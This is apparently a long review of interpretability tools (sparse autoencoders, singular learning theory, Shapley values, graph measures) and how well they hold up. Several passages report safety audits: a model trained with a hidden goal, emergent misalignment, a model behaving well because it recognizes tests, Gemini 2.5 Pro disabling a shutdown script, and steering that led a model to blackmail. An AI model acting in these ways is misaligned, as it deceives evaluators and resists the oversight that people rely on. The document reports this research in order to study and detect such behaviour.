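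They had predicted that a probe built on a few SAE latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, since it would rely on cleaner concepts. That turned out to be mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget dangerous knowledge. In a talk on the team's change of direction, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, summed up the pattern. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, linear probes and steering vectors do better than SAEs. (A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour.)

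This is to be expected, because a probe learns from labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE learns latents that reduce the reconstruction error across all text. If the concept is rare, the SAE may have no latent for it. If the concept lies in the 15% of variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct, no combination of latents will recover it, although a probe on the original activations might.

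### What audits need from a dictionary

SAEs have been more useful when researchers did not know what to look for. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The experiment doesn't show how much the SAE contributed, since the successful teams had other advantages too.

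The auditors couldn't have trained a probe for the goal because they had no labelled examples of it. They needed a list of readable clues, and one good clue could be enough. A dictionary can therefore be useful for this purpose even if it misses most features and depends on its random seed. These faults matter much more when an audit finds nothing, because the dictionary might lack the relevant latent. This makes SAEs better suited to finding a problem than to ruling one out.

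In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team used a dictionary to explain *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. The team compared latents before and after such training and found several that resembled malicious characters. Steering with the strongest, a "toxic persona" latent, could produce the misbehaviour or suppress it. The comparison required the same dictionary for both versions of the model, but that dictionary didn't have to be complete or unique. The steering experiment tested the direction directly, so its result doesn't depend on whether "toxic persona" is an accurate description.

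The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied less on the dictionary. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the measured rate rose to about 8%. According to Nanda, the vector came from the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". The DeepMind team writes that SAEs did not beat this simple method. The result supports the idea that concepts correspond to directions, which probes and SAEs share, but it does not support dictionary learning.

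A latent's description can also be a poor guide to what the latent does. In May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gave an example with the question "What is the color of grass?" Two latents were active, and both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent fed into later ones for the codes that computers use for colours, and suppressing it did change the model's answer to a question about the code for green. (These latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that spans several layers.)

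The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, scoring 0 if the right one came first and 1 if it came last. Given the texts that most activated each latent, it scored 0.457, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random order. Adding each latent's strongest connections to later latents improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each latent directly promoted improved it to 0.355. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the usual way of labelling latents gives little information about their effects.

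The same method helped in an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5. Of several latents related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting acting on desperation. Strengthening that latent made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario where it would otherwise have refused, and strengthening the others did not.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, address the problem earlier in the process by training an SAE on how much each unit contributes to the output instead of on its activations. In an image classifier, removing the 2% of channels that this method linked most closely to black widow spiders greatly reduced accuracy on the spiders and left other classes mostly unaffected. Choosing channels by their activations worked less reliably. They also applied the method to models of the retina, returning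 sparse coding to the study of vision.

### Changed priorities in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now starts with a safety problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that the prompt had not made clear which instruction took priority. Once they clarified this, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations. The team gave SAEs a lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment, but it still considers them powerful for finding things researchers did not expect.

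Anthropic continued to use SAEs in audits during 2026. Its June update calls them a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour, but notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. One remedy is to average the model's activations over each turn of the conversation and train the SAE on the averages. If 50 latents are active per token, a 500-token turn gives 25,000 activations to inspect with an ordinary SAE and 50 with one trained on averages.

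Averaging discards detail. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify which of ten turns a set of latents came from, it was right 74% of the time with the averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one. But in 77% of comparisons, it preferred the averaged latents as a full description of the turn. In one example, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about numbers and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

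Other tools are now used for the same purpose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of latents with ordinary text. One copy of the model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Like an SAE, the method is trained on reconstruction, which does not directly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

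Researchers have also returned to single units. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected units in open models by what activated them and what they added to the residual stream, without training anything. These units generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Superposition had been the main reason to give up on single units, but given these results, researchers who use an SAE now need to show that it improves on them.

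On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, the goal that made dictionaries attractive. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months, and to describing what models think at several levels of detail. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text may reveal less. That makes it more urgent to find tools that can monitor activations directly, whether or not they decompose the model.

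## Singular learning theory, from 2023

Sparse autoencoders, like most of the tools described so far, are used to look for structure in a network's activations. Singular learning theory instead concerns how much the weights can change before the predictions get worse. Sumio Watanabe developed it for Bayesian statistics, using algebraic geometry (the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations) and a version of free energy from physics. In 2023, researchers began estimating the theory's central quantity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), in trained neural networks.

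### Why counting weights fails

Bayesian statistics gives every setting of the weights a probability, the posterior, which is higher for settings that predict the data well. Classical results about the posterior assume that different settings make different predictions. Under that assumption, a model's complexity depends only on its number of weights.

Neural networks break this assumption. If a ReLU unit multiplies its input by a, and the next layer multiplies the unit's output by b, then doubling a and halving b doesn't change the network's output. If a × b = 6 fits the data, every positive pair with that product fits equally well, so the data constrain only the product of the two weights. Statisticians call such models *singular*.

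The LLC measures these constraints instead of counting weights. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at w exceeds the loss at the trained solution, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings where K(w) is below a tolerance ε. As ε goes to 0, this volume shrinks like

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC. Each time the tolerance halves, it takes λ more bits to specify an acceptable setting.

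| Excess loss K | Settings with K < ε | Size of that region | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² | −√ε to √ε | 2ε^(1/2) | ½ |
| u⁴ | −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | ¼ |
| (u + v)² | A strip along the line v = −u | Proportional to ε^(1/2) | ½ |
| u² + v² | A disc of radius √ε | πε | 1 |

Cutting ε to a hundredth of its value narrows the range to a tenth for the parabola, u², but only to about a third for the fourth power, which is flatter at the bottom. With (u + v)², a decrease in v can cancel an equal increase in u. Only the width of the resulting strip depends on ε, so the two weights together count as one constraint. In the round bowl, u² + v², the data constrain each weight separately. A model with d separately constrained weights has λ = d/2, and a weight that never affects the predictions adds nothing to λ.

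The LLC does not depend on steepness. For K = 100u², the range of u within any given tolerance is ten times narrower than for K = u², but both ranges shrink at the same rate when the tolerance is reduced, so λ is ½ in both cases.

### Free energy and generalization

In physics, free energy weighs the energy of a state against the number of ways of arranging it. Watanabe's version for a solution w* and n training examples is approximately

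F = n L(w*) + λ ln n,

where L is the average loss per example. A lower F means more posterior probability. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, but its λ is lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, A's extra loss adds 10 to F and its lower λ saves 69, so A is more probable. With 100,000 examples, the loss adds 1,000 and the lower λ saves only 115, so B is. The theory calls such switches phase transitions. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable.

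Enthusiasts hoped that singular learning theory would explain why large networks do well on new data. Joar Skalse denied that it does in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). The idea that networks favour functions that many weight settings can produce dates to the 1990s and doesn't require algebraic geometry. Patrick Foré replied, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, that people want more from the theory than it currently provides, such as results for finite amounts of data. He suggested that Skalse should have begun with that gap. Another commenter, replying under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory would fully settle the question once mathematicians had dealt with several remaining points.

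In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob objects that the formula becomes exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and that with finite data the error may grow exponentially with the number of weights. The theory also describes Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by gradient descent. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) narrows this gap by finding that a noisy form of gradient descent tends towards more singular solutions, but the result requires activation functions smoother than ReLU.

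### Estimating the coefficient

Exact values of λ are rare. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites exact results for deep linear networks, but derives only an upper bound for nonlinear networks with three layers. Lau and colleagues therefore proposed an estimate based on random sampling. They draw settings w near the trained weights w* with probability proportional to

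exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²),

where β sets how strongly the sampling avoids high losses and γ sets how strongly it stays near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − L(w*)).

For K = u², with γ negligible, the samples' average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimated learning coefficient is ½. For K = u⁴, the average excess loss is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is ¼.

In practice the samples come from *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which alternates small gradient steps with random noise. The estimate assumes that w* is at a minimum, that the samples stay near it and that SGLD reaches the intended distribution. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ keeps the samples closer to w* and reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, while too small a value may let them cross into another valley.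 *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that the estimate is probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size, and that proofs of convergence assume conditions that networks usually don't meet. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the sampler had to be tuned before it was numerically stable.

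### Stages of training and attention heads

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC estimate through the training of small transformers in 2024. Liam Carroll, a co-author, reports that the models' ability to learn from examples in their input emerged in discrete stages, which the team found from the geometry of the loss without specifying in advance what to look for. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) cites three studies in which the LLC estimate and the model's behaviour changed at the same time. George Wang and colleagues varied the weights of one attention head at a time, holding the rest fixed, and the resulting estimates separated heads whose roles were already known.

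These results show that the estimates carry information about learning, but not that they equal λ, because a biased measurement can still change at the right moments.

### Susceptibilities

In physics, a magnetic susceptibility measures how much a material's magnetization changes in a weak magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, defined a counterpart for networks. The "field" is a slight change in the data, such as more legal text, and the response is a change in φ, the excess loss when only one component's weights vary. If h is the proportion of new data, the susceptibility is

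χ = (1/nβ) × d(average of φ)/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The covariance appears because new data make settings with a high ΔL less probable. Suppose two equally likely settings have φ = 0.1 and 0.3, and ΔL = −0.2 and 0.2. The covariance is 0.02, so χ is −0.02. Adding the new data makes the second setting less likely, which lowers the average of φ. Researchers can therefore predict the response from samples around the existing model, without retraining it.

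Baker and colleagues measured how each attention head in a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters responded to thousands of individual tokens. The first principal component accounted for 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other, so the heads' responses mostly rose and fell together. A much smaller component linked repeated text to the model's induction circuit, a group of heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

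In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) removed the shared component and grouped 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M. They found 510 clusters, which remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Many clusters contain a single token, but the method also separates uses of the same token, such as a full stop in a decimal and one at the end of a sentence. Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger Pythia model. This is weak confirmation, because sparse autoencoders readily find describable features even in random networks.

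### Choosing training data

A stronger test is to use the susceptibilities to change what a network learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, collect them in a matrix χ with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each training example. To produce a desired change dμ, they calculate the smallest change in the examples' weights that should achieve it,

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the matrix's pseudo-inverse. If a single quantity has susceptibilities of 2, 0 and −1 to three examples, raising it by 1 requires changes of 0.4, 0 and −0.2.

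In the small transformer, they gave the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit zero, one, two or four times their normal weight in the loss. With zero weight, the circuit hardly formed in any of the four models they trained. With a higher weight, it formed earlier and more strongly. This is a modest success, since anyone who knew what the circuit does might have guessed that ignoring repeated text would keep it from forming.

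The result of Wang and Murfet's second experiment was harder to guess. They trained transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested, using data on which counting the opening and closing parentheses worked just as well as checking the nesting. They then used susceptibilities to find strings expected to raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other, and trained 100 models on each new dataset. They tested the models on incorrectly nested strings with equal counts, which a model that only counts gets wrong. Average accuracy was 31% with the original data. Adding strings that were nested except for two extra closing parentheses lowered it to 0.4%, as predicted, and every model learned to count. Adding strings chosen to discourage counting raised accuracy to 50%, but not for the predicted reason. These strings were supposed to raise the counting solution's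 LLC, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and the nesting solution's fell more.

The experiment also shows why a lower LLC doesn't guarantee the generalization people want. Both rules fit the original training data perfectly, but most models learned the one that fails on the test strings.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score answers during the training of language models, and often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted ones. Reweighting 74,508 pairs of answers raised accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on questions where the right answer was the more elaborate one, and average accuracy barely changed. A simple reweighting by length worked much worse.

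One side effect was a 44-point drop on easy safety questions that the model should have answered. Wang and colleagues traced it to 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Restoring those pairs' normal weights reduced the drop to 13 points. The new weights also improved accuracy on the hard questions by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in Llama.

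The calculation took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and the changes were far too large for the linear approximation to guarantee their effect. Wang and colleagues say the sampling is not under good theoretical control. They used the same benchmark to choose the weights and to measure success, though accuracy on a second benchmark, which they had consulted while tuning, fell by only 1.4 points. The results support susceptibilities as a practical tool but are weaker evidence about the role of singularities, because the covariance formula also holds for ordinary models and the method is closely related to influence functions, an older way of estimating the effect of individual training examples.

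### A comparison with a known circuit

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether the theory's measurements agree with a circuit found independently. They studied how Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets in nested strings. Using interventions alone, they identified 26 components that encode the brackets, track which are open, determine the type required and produce the answer. Removing the directions that track open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions hardly changed it.

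Ji and colleagues then measured the geometry of all 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks at 154 checkpoints. They changed one component's weights at a time and kept only changes that left the model's predictions almost intact. They needed this restriction because the usual sampler failed badly. After s steps of size η, random noise alone moves each weight by about √(ηs). With η = 0.00001 and 160 steps, each weight moves by about 0.04, which is about three times the size of a typical weight in the model. With larger steps, the weights moved by about seven times their size.

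With standard settings, every run ended outside the region where predictions were preserved. Most also gave a negative estimate, but a true local learning coefficient cannot be negative. Pulling the samples back strongly enough to keep them in the region overwhelmed the effect of the data, so the result depended only on the pull. Similar studies of large models need to report how far their samples moved, though these tests do not show that estimates in much smaller transformers failed in the same way.

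With the restricted measurements, the LLC estimate in the final model ranked the components similarly to zeroing their outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The true λ does not depend on how the weight perturbations are scaled, but the estimates did. When Ji and colleagues perturbed all weights by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to their size, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56.

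They also asked whether geometry and causal importance change at the same time during training. For each component, they compared changes in total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of removing the component. They used partial rank correlations to control for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation.

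Most of this agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's curvature with the typical removal effect across all components, instead of its own, the median correlation was still 0.50. With a randomly chosen component's removal effect, it was 0.26. Curvature followed a component's own effect better than other components' effects in 82% of cases, but the headline correlation would be a poor way to detect when a particular circuit forms.

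### Beyond ordinary curvature

Statisticians have long measured curvature with the Fisher information matrix, whose eigenvalues μ give the steepness in different directions. If the loss is a simple bowl, the LLC estimate is

½ × sum of τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ),

where τ plays the role of nβ and r is the spread of the samples before the loss is taken into account. David MacKay used this sum in 1992 to count a network's well-determined parameters. For three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, it gives about 0.05 when τr² = 0.001, almost all of it from the steepest direction. When τr² = 10,000, each direction contributes almost ½ and the total is 1.495. The estimate thus changes from a measure of total steepness to a count of constrained directions.

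Ji and colleagues calculated that this formula, which accounts only for curvature, typically leaves out 0.03% of the estimate at τr² = 10,000. Directions like u⁴, which distinguish λ from a count of curved directions, therefore made no visible difference at the settings they could test. The count also kept growing as τ increased, instead of levelling off at a value that could serve as λ.

The count was more specific to each component than total curvature was, but it did not capture the growth of the circuit. Changes in the count had a median correlation of 0.47 with changes in the effect of removing a component outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for components within it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained. Similarly, changing the loss from u² to 100u² leaves λ at ½, although moving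 the weight by the same amount now raises the loss 100 times as much.

A simpler measure, the curvature of the loss as a component's output is scaled up or down, correlated best with the effect of removing the component, at 0.97. This is unsurprising, since removing a component scales its output to zero, but the measure requires neither sampling nor singular learning theory.

The faulty sampler's estimates still followed the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, with a median correlation of 0.46. None of the local measurements followed it. But for changes from one checkpoint to the next, the correlation was only 0.02. An estimate can therefore follow the broad course of learning even when its samples are too far from the trained weights to measure the LLC.

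The clearest sign of useful information beyond curvature came from pairs of components. Ji and colleagues measured how changing one component alters the model's response to another, and compared this with the extra effect of removing both together. After they accounted for curvature, the two measures had a median correlation over training of 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit on three new sets of inputs, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs.

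## What predicts whether an imported tool works

The science a tool comes from is a poor guide to whether the tool will work. The tool's assumptions and how it has been tested are more informative. Interpretability borrowed both mean-field theory and the spin-glass picture of the loss surface from statistical physics. Mean-field theory correctly predicted how deep a network could be and still train, but the spin-glass picture relies on assumptions that real networks violate.

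| Tool | Assumption it needs | Do networks meet it? | Strongest test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and removing units | A unit's tuning shows what it contributes | In part, since other units can compensate | Removing units chosen on separate images | Durable for effects on particular classes, but not for overall importance |
| Fixed points | The same update repeats many times | By construction in recurrent and looped networks, but not in ordinary transformers | Predicting how removing one mode changes settling time | Durable where the update repeats |
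| Belief states | Researchers know the hidden states behind the data | By construction for artificial data, unknown for language | Separating belief states from next-token predictions | Durable in small transformers, open in language models |
| Spin glasses | Each path through the network has independent input | No | Looking for barriers between solutions | False confidence |
| Renormalization | Each layer coarsens data as physicists do | Evidence is against it | Passing Ising patterns through a trained machine repeatedly | False confidence |
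| Mean-field theory | Weights are random and layers are wide | By construction before training, if layers are wide | Predicting the greatest trainable depth | Durable |
| Information plane | Counting occupied bins measures information | Not in networks without noise | Replacing tanh units with ReLU units | The loss of information was an artifact, but the clustering behind it was real |
| Principal components of training paths | A smooth curve reflects orderly learning | No | Comparison with random walks | Artifact |
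| Probes | The network learned and uses what a probe can read | Not always | Detecting attacks in prompts unlike the training data | Useful as monitors, false confidence as evidence of use |
| CKA | Unrelated networks score near zero | Not if they are wide | Shuffling captions among images | Most of the convergence was an artifact, but agreement on neighbours survived |
| Activation patching | The patched activation carries the variable under study | Varies from case to case | Checking whether tracing predicts where edits work | Durable for measured effects, false confidence about where facts are stored |
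| Fourier analysis | The task is cyclic | By construction in modular addition | Removing the key waves | Durable for modular addition |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations are sums of a few recoverable features | Unknown | Recovering known features | Useful for finding leads, unreliable as an inventory |
| Local learning coefficient | Samples stay near the trained weights | Not in a billion-parameter model with standard settings | Choosing data to change what a network learns | Promising, though the estimates may not equal the coefficient |

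### What travels with a tool

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a mathematical form that several sciences share, such as the diffusion equation, a *computational template*. A template depends on assumptions that scientists have to justify again when they borrow it for a new field. Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers add that some templates, which they call *model templates*, also include a general idea of the kind of system they describe. The Ising model, for example, includes the idea of a system whose many parts fall into a common order because each one affects its neighbours.

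The Fourier transform assumes almost nothing about how a network works. Researchers can use it safely because it applies to any function on a cycle, but they learn little from finding waves until they test what the waves do. Renormalization came with a detailed picture in which layers keep what matters and discard the rest. Its equation carried over exactly to neural networks, but experiments then produced evidence against the picture.

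The idea of a detector, a cell that responds to one thing, came from electrophysiology and suited image networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a family of units that respond to similar curves at different angles, which resembles findings from decades of work on the visual cortex. The detector idea suits language models less well, because many of their units respond to several unrelated things.

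### Six questions to ask of a tool

Hu and colleagues propose rules for getting from a measurement to a claim about a mechanism. Researchers should treat their choice of what to study, such as a unit or a circuit, as a hypothesis. They should distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, and a component's effect from its job. They should then work out how the components' jobs fit together and what stays the same across training runs. At every step, they should ask how much the result depends on how they measured it. These rules apply to findings, but researchers can also ask six questions about the tool itself.

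One predictor is whether the tool's assumption holds by construction or has been measured. Mean-field theory is the best example, because it assumes random initial weights and developers do draw them at random. Sparse autoencoders don't fit the pattern, since one design recovered nearly all the known features in a test where the standard guarantee didn't apply. An assumption can also hold automatically and be uninformative, as with the renormalization equation, which is equally true of random weights.

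A numerical prediction made in advance is hard to explain away. Park and Rusch's forecast of settling times is the clearest example. But Nanda and colleagues successfully explained how a network does modular addition without such a prediction, by inspecting the trained weights to find the key frequencies. A correct prediction can also support a poor theory, as when the spin-glass account correctly implied that larger networks would reach more similar losses.

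The null model has to match the claim being tested. For a claim about the path a network takes during training, the null is a random walk. For a claim that two models are similar, it is the similarity that remains after shuffling the inputs. For gender bias in GPT-2, it was the same architecture with random weights, which showed hardly any bias. Mean-field theory is the exception here because it describes random networks, so comparing trained networks with random ones cannot test it.

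Interventions confirmed the account of modular addition, since removing the key waves left the network worse than guessing. Successful edits misled researchers about causal tracing, because edits worked at almost any layer. An intervention is most informative when rival explanations predict different results. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice, in which both halves of a motor area stay active while the animal waits to move. Activity quickly recovered when experimenters briefly silenced one half, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. The results suggest that either half can maintain the plan to move and restore it in the other.

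It also matters whether the explanation is unique. The belief-state work became much more convincing when a second data source separated belief states from next-token predictions. Sparse autoencoders are again the exception, because an auditor can still find a crucial clue in a dictionary that changes with the random seed. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and reject the search for a single true way to divide up a network. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and choose the level that suits their purpose. This is a good argument against demanding one level of description, but it doesn't help when two circuits at the same level predict different results for the same intervention, because at most one of them can be right.

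The last question is whether the tool uses the complete recording and free intervention that are possible in networks but not in brains. Activation patching does, but such access doesn't guarantee that a tool will work. Jonas and Kording had complete access to a simulated chip, and the neuroscience methods they applied still did not reveal how it worked. Probes are useful monitors even though they only record and don't intervene.

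Findings seem most likely to last when someone has checked the tool's assumption and the tool makes a prediction that an experiment could have disproved. No single criterion is enough to identify the durable findings. Fixed points and mean-field theory met both conditions, while the spin-glass account made a prediction but rested on an unchecked assumption.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, and the six questions were not based on them. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute different amounts. To explain a model's output, researchers treat the features of the input as the players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and the others take values from a baseline, such as the training data. Feature i then receives

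φ_i = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features and |S| is the number in S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φ_i is the average amount that feature i adds as the features join one at a time, over every possible order.

Suppose a loan model gives a score of 0 at the baseline, 4 with only the applicant's income filled in, 2 with only the savings, and 8 with both. Income adds 4 if it is filled in first and 6 if it is filled in second, so its share is the average, 5. Savings add 2 or 4, so their share is 3. The shares add up to 8, and the two features split the extra 2 points that come from having both.

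SHAP, a tool that approximates Shapley values, is arguably the most popular method of its kind, according to *The Explanation Game* (2025). Part of its appeal is that it is *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linear means that if a model only adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone.

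Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these same properties make the shares unreliable for predicting how the output would change if a feature changed, which people often use them to do. For example, if a model has one feature, with an actual value of 5 and a baseline value of 0, completeness forces the attribution to equal the output at 5 minus the output at 0.

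| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 5 | As the feature increases from 5 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | Output rises | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | Output falls | 2 |
| C | 5 | 3 | Output rises as in A | −2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | Output rises as in A | 0 |

Models A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a change. Models A, C and D respond identically near 5 but have different attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival, but Model D shows why that doesn't follow.

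The theorem extends this to many features. For any behaviour near the actual input and any attribution, a sufficiently rich class of models contains one with both. Someone who answers "rising" 70% of the time, without looking at the model, will be right about 70% of rising models and 30% of falling ones. These figures add up to 100%, and no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total. The theorem requires that the feature can vary around its actual value, the baseline includes values farther away, and the class includes functions made of straight pieces, as the class of ReLU networks does. It doesn't cover linear models, where the attributions work. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argues more generally that the guarantees hold mainly for models simple enough not to need explaining.

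The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may not produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution had indicated how the output would change. SHAP was close to guessing, both on which direction of change would raise the output and on whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Simpler methods such as the gradient did better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. Changing the feature and rerunning the model answers these questions directly.

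Another defence is that Shapley values measure a different kind of importance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this defence because earlier advocates had promised that the values would reflect any effect a feature has on the output. The defence is sound if users only want to divide credit among features, but accepting it means giving up the claim that attracted many of them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) recommends the values only in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

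Other researchers have tried to repair SHAP. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* keeps Shapley's formula and changes how the scores are defined. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model and that the problem is relying on one model. If income and debt are strongly correlated, a model from one training run may rely mostly on income and a model from the next on debt. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over 25 or more models makes the ranking more stable, but it reports interchangeable features as tied. Averaging also doesn't resolve Bilodeau and colleagues' objection, because each attribution in the average still depends on how a model behaves far from the input.

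Asking the six questions would have raised most of these concerns. Shapley shares always add up, so their total can't test the explanation. Shapley proved that only one division of credit satisfies the axioms, but many different models can produce that division. The important assumption is that a feature's share shows the effect of changing that feature. The method's construction doesn't guarantee this, and direct interventions contradicted it.

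The method also did badly in a comparison between trained networks. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, making it a useful clue. In another it appeared equally often on both, and in a third it was absent. The AUROC of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, so they had relied on it. Yet for five attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, the watermark's presence in the picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. Some of that importance was deserved, because networks that had never seen the watermark did slightly worse when it appeared, but the methods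 should have given the area clearly more importance in the networks that relied on the watermark.

Shapley values are therefore among the tools that give false confidence. The arithmetic is correct, but it is a mistake to treat a division of credit as a prediction of what a change would do.

### Graphs from network neuroscience

Network neuroscience represents the brain as a graph, with regions as nodes and connections as edges, and summarizes the graph's shape. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop paper, proposes doing the same for transformers. It reports no transformer experiments, but it lists eight hypotheses and, for each one, the result that would count against it.

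One hypothesis concerns small-world structure, in which nodes form tight clusters but short paths connect distant ones. The usual measure is

σ = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand),

where C is the amount of clustering, L is the average path length, and the "rand" values come from random graphs. If a graph has four times the clustering of a random one and paths 10% longer, σ is 4/1.1, or about 3.6.

The answer depends largely on the choice of random graph. In a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, where heads affect only later layers, a head in the first layer can affect 132 others, while a head in the eleventh can affect 12. Early heads may look like hubs simply because they come first. The paper therefore requires random graphs that preserve the order of the layers and the density of connections. It also requires researchers to state what the nodes and edges are, which prompts they used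 and what behaviour the graph should predict.

The first question gives the most reason for caution. A graph assigns each connection a fixed strength, but self-repair changes how components affect each other once one of them is removed. Researchers can also build the graph in many ways. With three options for each of five choices, they could run 243 analyses, and about 12 would pass a 5% threshold by chance if there were no real effect. The choices overlap, so the exact number would differ, but the salmon study shows that running many uncorrected tests can produce false findings. Vilas and colleagues cite the judgement that neuroscience's attempts to explain cognition from complete wiring maps "overpromised and underdelivered".

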